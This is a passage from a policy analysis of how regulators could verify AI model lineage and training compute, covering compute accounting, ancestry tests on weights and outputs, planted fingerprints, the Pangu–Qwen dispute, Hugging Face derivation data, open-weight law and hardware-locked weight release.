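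Claims about everything a company has done are harder still to prove. To show that it trained no model above a threshold, a company has to account for all its chips, which research on treaties calls compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests recording the chip time each certified job used. If inspectors know how many chips the company has and the company says they ran almost continuously, the company can account for all that chip time only by disclosing every job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes much the same method, with signed receipts that add up to the capacity of the data centre.

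Suppose B has 1,024 H100s for 30 days, or about 737,000 chip-hours, and an inspector wants to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed that run would take about 281,000 chip-hours, so B must account for the other 456,000, or 62% of the total. If the inspector assumes half speed, the hidden run would take twice as many chip-hours, and B has to account for only 24%. The 62% requirement is safer, but an honest company with poor records might not meet it.

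A company can also pad its declared jobs, for example by reporting ten hours for work that took six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that padding often makes it difficult to verify compute use from declared jobs, and that physically limiting the connections between groups of chips can avoid this problem. Groups of chips that can't communicate quickly can't take part in one large training run, whatever jobs the company declares. The limit works for huge pre-training runs but not for fine-tuning a small model, which may need only a few chips.

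For derivative models, the greater obstacle is knowing which chips to count. Treaty proposals are written for large clusters that governments can find, but a fine-tuner can rent chips from one cloud company in January and another in March. An official who sees only one company's invoices will miss the rest of the compute.

### The parent's share

Every proof of a fine-tune takes the starting weights as given. In the honest example, A's training accounts for 86% of the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the cumulative total for B's model. The Commission accepts a 30% error in A's estimate, which is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly twice as much as B used. Even an exact proof of B's compute would therefore barely improve the accuracy of the total.

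The one-third test has the same weakness. B's fine-tune is 17% of A's declared 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If A had used only 1.4 × 10²⁴, B would exceed the one-third threshold, and nothing in B's evidence would reveal it. The finished weights don't establish how much compute A used, because models of the same size can be trained on very different numbers of tokens.

Only evidence from A's own run can fill this gap. A's proof would have to end at the hash where B's begins, and a system that combines proofs could then merge the two. If A kept no transcript during training, it can't create a trustworthy one afterwards, though invoices and power records may survive. B can prove what data it added, or that its own compute stayed below a fixed number of FLOP, without A's help. It needs A's evidence when a rule depends on their combined compute or on the ratio of B's compute to A's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues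 therefore go too far when they conclude that nothing further down the chain is verifiable unless pre-training is.

### Cost, secrecy and chip makers

Critics of zero-knowledge proofs usually object first to the overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. They project that sampling would reduce the trainer's overhead to a few per cent. Liu and Sharma measured an overhead of 19%, though on much smaller models and with weaker protection against a determined cheater. For a small company the objection still holds. A fine-tune that used $200 of chip time would cost about $200,000 to prove at VeriLoRA's ratio, and no regulator could reasonably require that.

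Methods that re-run the training compromise confidentiality because the auditor needs the weights and data. Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs both address this problem. The blueprint keeps the training specification private, and an outsider could work out only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Secrecy also disadvantages the people whom data rules protect, because the novelist still depends on B or a court to open the commitment.

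The methods differ most in how much they require trust in chip makers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of vendors own the designs behind TEEs, so rival states would be unlikely to accept them as the basis of a treaty. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Open designs would remove the dependence on one vendor but take longer, because countries would have to agree on them. The cheaper version of their own blueprint still requires trust in a vendor, because it relies on signed software in commercial network cards. Only the version that uses an auditor's own device avoids this.

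The objection is weaker for a regulator checking companies inside one market. An EU official who already accepts a cloud company's invoices could also accept an attestation signed by an NVIDIA chip in that company's data centre. To understate its compute, B would then have to defeat the chip's protection and also get the cloud company to falsify its bills.

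## Missing or false records, and tests that infer ancestry from the weights

Chip attestations and cloud bills can confirm company B's declarations only if B keeps a record and names its parent in it. The fifth condition is that somebody can detect a missing or false record. Signed records alone can't meet this condition, because a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the parent. Researchers have therefore built tests that infer ancestry from a model's weights or its answers. When the tester has both models' weights, the best tests identify nearly every fine-tuned child. They do much worse on distilled models, and none measures compute.

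### What a linked chain can't reveal

Three similar terms describe protection against tampering:

- If a record is tamper-evident, anyone who checks it can tell that somebody has changed it.
- If it is tamper-resistant, changing it is difficult or expensive.
- If it is tamper-proof, nobody can change it at all.

No lineage system is tamper-proof. Signed lineage records are tamper-evident, because an edited copy fails the signature or hash check, and a trusted execution environment is tamper-resistant, because an attacker would have to break the chip's protection.

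These terms apply only to records that exist. A model runs without its signature file, and a site can remove the file without changing the weights. If the publisher used a public log, anyone with the original files can still find the entry by hashing them, but hashing a modified copy won't find it.

Suppose company E fine-tunes A's base model and releases the result as its own work. The chain would reveal any change to A's record, but E has no reason to change it. E can publish no record, as most developers do, or sign a new one that lists no ancestors. The new record would pass every check, just as it would if E had trained the model from scratch.

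Company B, which named its parent, gets more from the system. It can prove which files it started from and what A had declared about them, so if A's scanned books turn out to be pirated, B can show that it relied on A's statement. Linked records therefore protect honest developers better than they expose dishonest ones. They can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because an official looking for models built on A's would find B immediately and miss E.

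### Tests that need no record

A tester can look for an undeclared parent in the weights, in the model's answers, or in a fingerprint that the parent's developer planted. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights, as do Shang and colleagues and Cisco. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses only the models' answers. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) propose planted fingerprints.

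Some of these tests are designed to rule out a null hypothesis, the assumption that the models are unrelated in some defined sense. Others produce a score and apply a cut-off. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of related pairs that a test links. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it links, and precision is the share of its links that are correct.

| Test | Access needed | Null hypothesis or score | Published results |
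|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Weights of both models, which must share a design | Null: the models started from independent random weights | Caught all 69 related pairs among 210; the tester chooses the false-positive rate |
| Zhu and colleagues, flexible version | Weights of both models, of any design | Same null, without an exact guarantee | Near zero for every related pair; spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs |
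| Shang and colleagues | Weights of both models, the parent's starting weights, test questions | Similarity score; 0.3 or more indicates the same family | For language models, 97–99% recall and 1–3% false positives |
| Cisco | Weights and metadata of both models | Score from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.70 | 107 of 111 pairs correct |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Queries to both models and to unrelated models | Null: the suspect agrees with the parent no more than with the unrelated models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
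| Planted fingerprints | Queries to the suspect, and the secret prompts | Share of secret prompts that draw the planted answer | From 0% to 100% after fine-tuning, depending on the method |

### Comparing weights

The exact test relies on the fact that a network's internal units have an arbitrary order. Random starting weights decide what unit 17 in a layer ends up doing, so if two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special connection to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning normally keeps the order, so unit 17 in a parent still corresponds to unit 17 in its child. Zhu and colleagues pair the units of two models by similarity and measure how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least that close if the null hypothesis were true.

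They tried this on 21 models with the 7-billion-weight Llama design. For every related pair, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, the smallest number the software could represent. When they compared Llama 2 with each of four unrelated models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The guarantee holds if the developer used an ordinary training method and nobody altered the model afterwards to hide its origin. The flexible version drops those assumptions and compares how the units respond to text. It can also find which parts of two models are related. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. The flexible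 test gave values between 0.027 and 0.809 at four points in training. The lowest would count as a false alarm at the common 5% cut-off, but it is far from the values for related pairs.

Shang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) designed their test for formal complaints. A model owner first queries the suspect model to establish grounds for suspicion, then asks a trusted authority to obtain the weights through legal channels and compare them. The authority builds a third, artificial model with the weights θ₀ + θₚ − θ꜀, where θₚ is the parent's weights, θ꜀ is the suspect's, and θ₀ is the weights from which the parent's training started. The artificial model represents whatever the fine-tuning changed or removed.

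The authority gives all three models the same inputs and converts their outputs into lists of numbers. If the suspect is a child, its knowledge and the artificial model's should add up to the parent's. A small network, which the researchers trained on model families with known histories, combines the suspect's and artificial model's lists and scores how well the result matches the parent's. In tests on image classifiers, scores for parents and children peaked at 0.83–0.88, for grandparents at 0.54–0.57 and for great-grandparents at 0.39–0.45. Unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.20.

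The test can therefore reject a false claim of parenthood as well as find a hidden parent. Someone might claim to have made the parent of a successful model when they made only its grandparent. In the Llama 3 family, a true parent outscored a false one 97.7% of the time.

The results on language models are impressive but rest on small samples of 27 models in the Llama family and 51 in the Qwen family. On the same models, an earlier method wrongly linked 33% of unrelated Llama pairs and 21% of unrelated Qwen pairs. The researchers also lacked the random weights from which Meta began training Llama 3.1, so they used Meta's finished base model as θ₀ and treated its first fine-tunes as the parents. To test whether E's model descends directly from A's base model, an authority would need A's own starting weights, which A may not have kept.

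Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is easier to use and runs on an ordinary processor. It first compares the models' configuration files. If those are inconclusive, it compares five features of the weights, such as the geometry of the table that turns tokens into numbers. It reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score, because independent developers often use the same tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia, for example, both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

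Cisco wrote both the tool and the benchmark, which has 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones, including several that Cisco chose because they were difficult. All four errors involved models heavily rebuilt from a parent, which implies that the tool caught 51 of the 55 related pairs and linked none of the unrelated ones. With only 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

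The first stage is also looser than Cisco's own definition of a derivative. It can count two models as related because their architecture specifications are identical, before the tool has loaded any weights. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution does not accept architectural similarity as sufficient evidence, so an accusation would also need the comparison of weights.

### Comparing answers

When a company offers its model only as a paid service, outsiders can't inspect the weights and have to test the model's answers instead. Nikolić and colleagues send the same 3,000 random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both give the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the researchers send the same prompts to a set of unrelated control models. They infer descent only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more than with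 every control.

The evaluation covered more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. The true parent was the suspect's closest match 93% of the time in one benchmark and 89% in the other. Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. For example, two medical models from different companies might often agree because they learned from similar texts. When the tester suspected a particular parent from the start, precision was close to 100%.

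Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four randomly chosen controls instead of the full set, precision fell to 55% in one benchmark and below 10% in the other, which had a wider variety of models. An accused company should therefore ask which controls the accuser used.

Similar outputs can also mislead without a good baseline. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did, so a test based only on outputs would have misidentified which models were related.

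Other query methods use prompts chosen to distinguish a model from others. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a true-positive rate of 95.6% in one configuration. *Stemma* (2026) needs the parent's exact next-token scores but only text from the suspect, so it suits a developer checking a rival's online service. Like the work of Nikolić and colleagues, it assumes that the suspect's provider is not actively trying to evade the test.

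### Fingerprints that the developer plants

Before releasing a model, a developer can prepare for a dispute by training it to give secret answers to secret prompts. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it was probably derived from the developer's model. The usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, the share of secret prompts that produce their secret answers.

The teams that invent these methods also do most of the testing, and their results conflict. *KinGuard* reports that fine-tuning erased one earlier fingerprint entirely and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable. KinGuard's own fingerprint largely survived, with a success rate near 100% even after the model was merged with another. *DNF* reports that IF, an earlier fingerprint that seems to be the same as IF-SFT or a close variant, kept a 100% success rate after fine-tuning, while a different one fell to 0%. The models and training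 data differed, so both results may be right, and a developer choosing a fingerprint would need a neutral comparison.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantisation and that most survived further fine-tuning. Fingerprinting does not help with models already released without a fingerprint. The secret behind a fingerprint also becomes much less useful once the developer reveals it in court.

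### Heavier modification and distillation

The best weight tests fail only after extreme fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself, which puts it over the EU's one-third line. The exact test still linked the two models, with a p-value too small to represent. *SELF* (2025), which compares mathematical properties of the weight tables, found that a Llama 2 model stayed close to its original even after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance. The tests therefore work well on models from the rare modifiers who owe duties under the EU's compute criterion.

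Repeated modification weakens the evidence more gradually. In Shang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the similarity score fell with each round of fine-tuning but stayed above that of unrelated models. Removing some of the weights also reduced detection, more for language models than for image classifiers. Removing half of them seriously damaged the models too.

Distillation is much harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it started from its own random weights, so their test would be correct to find no link. One case that Cisco's tool missed was a four-layer model distilled from a 12-layer model twice as wide. Cisco calls such cases a fundamental limit of comparing weights.

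Shang and colleagues tried to work around this by distilling the suspect into a model with the parent's architecture and then testing that copy. They evaluated the method only on image classifiers.

| Accuracy of the distilled student | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|
| 65.4% | 76% |
| 50.3% | 54% |
| 48.6% | 36% |

The parent's own accuracy was 89.9%. The researchers call the first result almost perfect detection, but the test missed about a quarter of the cases, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for language models.

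If a weight test missed a teacher model, that wouldn't change the student's compute under the EU's count, but it would matter for the training data summary and for licences such as Gemma's. Regulators can't rely on weight tests to enforce those rules.

### The Pangu dispute

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by expanding its weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continuing the training. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.

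Each layer of a language model has four tables of attention weights, which control how the model relates one token to others. The researchers calculated the standard deviation (the spread) of the numbers in each table and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely two models' curves rose and fell together.

| Attention table | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B |
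|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves stayed nearly identical when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3.1-70B, and similar when Alibaba expanded one of its small Qwen models into a mixture of experts.

This was a good reason to investigate but weak proof. The researchers compared only a few models and gave no false-positive rate. Correlations within the Qwen family, which includes separately trained sizes, reached 0.9, not far below 0.927. The curves also depend partly on a model's architecture, as the researchers acknowledge, so two developers with similar designs could get similar curves. A p-value for a correlation normally tests whether it differs from zero, which doesn't help identify derived models because unrelated models routinely reach 0.5.

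Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei replied that some of its code followed open-source practice and that it had marked and licensed those parts properly (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show where the weights came from.

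It was hard to put questions to the accusers. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names, and somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026) that an essay by a self-described Huawei employee also circulated online.

Wang Yunhe, who then ran the Huawei lab, acknowledged on the company's internal network that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch. He said the open-source components came legitimately from the public community and infringed nobody's rights, according to 凤凰网's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on his later start-up. "Components" could mean code or weights, so his statement doesn't settle the question either.

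Outsiders and Huawei could both have produced better evidence. Both models' weights were public, so outsiders could have run a test with a known error rate, such as the flexible version that Zhu and colleagues had published five months earlier. Huawei could have released checkpoints from the first days of training, or the kind of transcript used in proofs made during training. If the run did begin from random weights, the earliest checkpoint would show it.

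### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi 2.5

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, released the model Composer 2 in 2026. Cisco describes it as partly built on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cisco mentions this as a known fact, not as a finding from its toolkit or any other test.

Outsiders would have had trouble testing Composer 2's ancestry by the strongest methods. Cisco's tool works only on models with downloadable weights, and customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's own product. An outsider could still compare the two models' answers. *Stemma* requires exact next-token scores from the parent but only text from the suspected derivative, and a tester could get those scores because Kimi's weights are public. The product's instructions to Composer 2 would affect its answers, which is why *Stemma* treats a model and its deployment settings together.

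Pangu's ancestry remains disputed even though its files were public, while Composer 2's is accepted although its files are private. Even when the parent model is agreed, a regulator still has to establish how much compute went into the further training. "Partly built" could describe a light fine-tune or a training run that used more than a third of Kimi's training compute, and only the second would make Cursor a provider under the EU's compute criterion. To determine which it was, a regulator would need Cursor's training logs and cloud invoices.

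### What a court could take from a test

A low p-value is strong evidence that two models are related, but it does not show which was copied from the other. The independence test gives the same result for a parent and child as for two children of the same parent. Dates usually settle the direction of copying, and a log entry showing that A signed its files before E released anything would help. Shang and colleagues' score can distinguish a parent from a grandparent, but only after training on model families with known histories.

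Small error rates can also produce many false accusations. Suppose an official screens 10,000 models for descent from A's, and 100 really are descendants. At 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the test would flag 97 descendants and 198 unrelated models, so about two out of three accusations would be wrong. With the exact test, the official could require a p-value below one in a million and expect no false alarms, but that test works only when the official has all the weights and the models share a design.

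The official also has to know which models to test as possible parents. Cisco's tool can compare a model against fingerprints of about 150 base models, which covers many likely parents. It can't identify a parent that isn't in the database, such as a stolen model that its owner never published.

Kinship between models also doesn't provide the information that compute and data rules require. Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2 for conversation, and Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens, produce the same p-value in the exact test because both values are too small to represent. An official can't use the result to determine which model used more compute, what data E added, or whether E trained the model before or after a legal duty began.

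Kinship is more useful to the novelist from the earlier example. If a court has established that A trained on her book, a match would also connect E's model to the book, even if E kept its own data secret.

A sensible investigation would start with queries, which need nobody's permission, and use a suspicious result to justify an order to hand over the weights. The tester should record the hash of every file it compares, so that E can't later claim that the tester used the wrong model. If E had published no record, a strong match would give the official a reason to demand E's training logs. If E had signed a record listing no ancestors, the official would also have a signed false statement.

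## Open-weight releases and the places where records could be checked

The sixth condition is that an authority with legal power must check the records and be able to respond, even after the weights are public. An official who proves that company E signed a false record, for example, needs some way to act on it. Once copies are in circulation, officials depend mainly on the hubs that distribute models, the cloud companies that rent out chips, the customers who buy finished products and the auditors who inspect developers.

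### What changes once the weights are public

Suppose a court rules that company A had no right to train its model on 200,000 scanned books. A could switch the model off the same day if it had only sold access. If A published the weights, it can delete its download page, but existing copies will keep working and A's signature on them will stay valid. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, also notes that published weights can't be recalled. Records would help an official find exact copies and derivatives with accurate records, but not a quantised copy whose publisher kept no record.

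The people who modify open models also differ from the companies that most AI laws are written for. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models are small enough to run on a personal device. In the download data analysed by Longpre and colleagues, models made by unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only models less than a year old. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% and those from US developers for 15.8%. Individuals have no compliance department, and officials may know only their account names.

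A single chain can also cross several legal systems. A Chinese laboratory might publish a base model, a student in Brazil might fine-tune it, an anonymous volunteer might quantise the result and upload it to an American hub, and a clinic in Germany might install it. EU officials can easily reach only the clinic. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. All four are Chinese, so European and American regulators will often find the top of the chain hardest to reach.

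If A goes bankrupt, anyone who holds its files can hash them and sign a statement that they existed on a certain date, but nobody can supply the compute figure or the list of datasets. The weights may preserve a little evidence about the hardware. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) describes a search for traces of the random values from which training began. In six Chinese models released since April 2026, those traces matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and for two of the six the investigators reproduced the match on physical chips. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. Even if proven, the chip type would supply only one of the four inputs to the hardware estimate of compute, and it would not identify the training data.

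### The population on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted 3.27 million models in November, of which 441,895 were tagged as text generators, according to *Spanner*. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that publishers created about 101,000 models on the platform in 2022 and 1.15 million in 2025.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the metadata of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a recorded derivation for 750,495 of them, or 29%. The other 71% include models whose developers trained them from scratch and models whose publishers never filled in the parent, and the metadata gives no way to tell these apart. After cleaning, the family network contained 685,139 models. Some fall into more than one category:

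| Type | Models in the network |
|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantised models | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |

Only 29,286 models had both a recorded parent and a recorded child. Adding the base models brings the number of models that anyone had built on to about 91,000, or 13% of the network. Other publishers need these models' records, so the most important records are far fewer than the total suggests. But a publisher doesn't know at release whether anyone will build on a model.

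Model family trees are mostly wide and shallow, but some are very deep. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found branches of nearly 40 generations. IBM's Granite 3.1 had a more ordinary tree, with 147 models over five generations. IBM's base model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own. Depth matters because a single missing record leaves a chain incomplete. If each publisher had a 95% chance of producing a record, a chain of five models would be complete 77% of the time and a chain of 40 only 13% of the time.

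Licences can also change between a parent model and its child. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them. Most changes went from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms, yet when children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires passing on Gemma's terms. Some publishers may have meant to license only their own contribution, and others may have accepted a default. Either way, someone who reads only the child's page will get the wrong idea of what the law allows. The problem is worse when models are built into applications: *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application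 dropped restrictive clauses.

Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". They saw this wording in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantised models, which suggests that it comes from the training libraries people use. That is encouraging for lineage records, because the same libraries could record the parent's hash.

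To measure how much the existing pages could contribute, Erfan and colleagues ran an AI SBOM generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The resulting files averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Every file had all the fields that the CycloneDX format requires, but only 39% named a dataset, 73% had a licence, and 211 files had a description with real content. The score counts whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true. The licence was one of the better-filled fields, but it often changes between parent and child models.

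A publisher's name can also obscure a model's origin, even when the publisher discloses it. NVIDIA openly documents which of its Nemotron models began from Alibaba's Qwen. In an August 2026 study, Chang and colleagues asked whether that origin was still detectable after NVIDIA had trained the models further and released them under its own name. For the 27 Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, they found the 100 models in a catalogue of 1,159 that behaved most similarly. Qwen models made up 28.1% of these neighbours but only 14.9% of the catalogue. When they compared weights in a smaller catalogue, the corresponding shares were 20.9% and 12.0%.

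Nemotron models that started from NVIDIA's own weights also leaned towards Qwen in their behaviour, at 20.4%, but not in their weights. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, though the researchers could not rule out differences between the two catalogues. They also warn that similarity does not prove descent. The link they found between the two families would justify further questions, but not an accusation about a particular model.

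### What the law asks of open releases

The EU's AI Act reduces the duties of open-source providers. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or an information package for companies that build on the model. The exemption has limits:

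- The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- It does not apply to models with systemic risk.
- Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or sets a limit on the number of users does not qualify, and neither does a model that the provider charges for.

The exemption applies where developers further down the chain most need a compute figure. If A releases its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model as open source, it has no duty to document its compute. B may then never learn the figure that sets its own threshold, and could fall back on the EU's much stricter substitute threshold. The AI Office can still ask A for information, but A may have kept no record of its compute. Requiring open-source providers to publish this one figure would be a small burden and would help the small companies that the exemption is supposed to protect.

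China's proposed export controls also treat published models leniently. The draft, proposed on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It applies to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to foreign users who reach them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for future open-source exports. Exempting published weights is realistic, since an export licence can't bring them back. Licensing new releases might matter more for lineage, because Chinese officials would have a file on a base model before anyone abroad could download it. As AsiaOne describes it, the draft has no provision for sharing that file with downstream developers in Europe.

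The constitutional position in the US is unsettled. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Requiring developers to publish a record is less restrictive than requiring a licence to publish a model, but it raises its own free-speech question, as xAI's challenge to California's data law shows.

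### Distillation leaves no file to trace

Everything so far assumes that a child's developer started from the parent's files. This autumn's biggest dispute over model origins concerned distillation, in which the developer doesn't receive those files. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

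*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, before the advisory. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Public evidence can't settle how much distillation contributed, because that would require comparing these models with versions trained without American outputs.

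Lineage is hard to establish because the evidence is split between the two companies. The American company has logs showing which accounts sent which prompts, but doesn't know what the customer did with the answers. The Chinese company knows what it trained on, but naming an American teacher model in a signed record would amount to admitting that it broke the American company's terms. Tests that compare weights can't supply the missing evidence.

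The gap then carries over to derivative models. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, and 27 Nemotron models contain Alibaba's Qwen weights. If the accusations hold for those particular models, which nobody has shown publicly, then some American products derive from American teacher models by way of Chinese ones, and no record at any step would show it.

EU law gives regulators limited power here. Providers, including open-source ones, must supply a training data summary that names any teacher models on the EU market. A company that omits a teacher takes a legal risk, and the AI Office can question it. But the Office would have nothing to check the answers against unless the teacher's owner cooperated.

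### Weights that open only on approved hardware

Developers who want to keep control can avoid publishing readable weights at all. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, released an open specification for this in September, the Weight Custody Manifest. The builder sends the customer an encrypted model, and the customer's server can decrypt it only after proving what software and hardware it is running. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, writing in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, describe a process with these steps:

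1. The builder and a custodian, who holds the decryption key, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved serving software and the hardware evidence they require.
2. The customer's server asks the custodian's key service for access and receives a challenge that works only once.
3. The server's processor, and its GPU if the policy requires it, signs the challenge together with a hash of the running software and a temporary public key.
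4. The key service checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the software's hash with the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key so that only that running program can use it. Otherwise the server gets nothing.

The server must then renew its permission at set intervals or stop answering and wipe the key. The aim, Siddique writes, is that "WCM protects the model from the customer." Renewal gives A something close to the power to recall the model, which it loses by publishing the weights. If a court ruled against A over its scanned books, A could stop renewing permissions, and compliant servers would shut the model down.

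There is little public evidence that it works. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the downloadable demonstration runs both sides in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique's trial run released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version, which shows that the decision logic works. The 91 tests in the public suite include some for derivative lineage but skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not independent certification.

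Two weaknesses would remain on real hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce evidence that looks genuine, and researchers have documented physical attacks of that kind. Approving a program also doesn't make it safe, because the customer can use any function it has for exporting the weights.

Attested release can't protect weights that are already public, because anyone with a readable copy of A's model can run it without a key, and A can't encrypt copies it doesn't hold. The same would be true after a single leak. Attested release is therefore a way to license a closed model to run on somebody else's machines. It could produce excellent lineage records for a customer that fine-tunes inside the protected environment, but officials need another source of records for the millions of models on Hugging Face.

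### What the hubs can check

A model hub holds the files, the uploader's account, the tags and the download counts. It can hash every upload and compare the result with the hashes that base-model developers have signed. It is also the only place that could routinely run weight tests on both the parent and child models. It has no access to the training run, so it can't verify a compute figure or a list of datasets.

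A hosting platform can refuse to host a model, hide it from search or require an entry in the parent field before the page goes live. Deleting models because of a test result would be a mistake, since a 2% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 23,000 of the models created in 2025. Asking the uploader for an explanation is much easier than defending a wrong deletion.

A hub can also concentrate on the models that people use most. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A small team could look at that many by hand.

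People can avoid a hub by sending files directly, using another site or, like Cursor, offering the model only as a service. An article in Tech Policy Press responds to the common argument that restrictions only drive bad actors elsewhere. It argues that these people would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a big cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. That is fairly convincing for a model with a trillion weights. But someone needs to download a model that fits on a laptop only once, and may have done so years ago.

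The hub would pay for most of the checking, including staff to handle appeals. Uploaders would have very little extra work if their training library filled in the fields.

### What cloud companies can check

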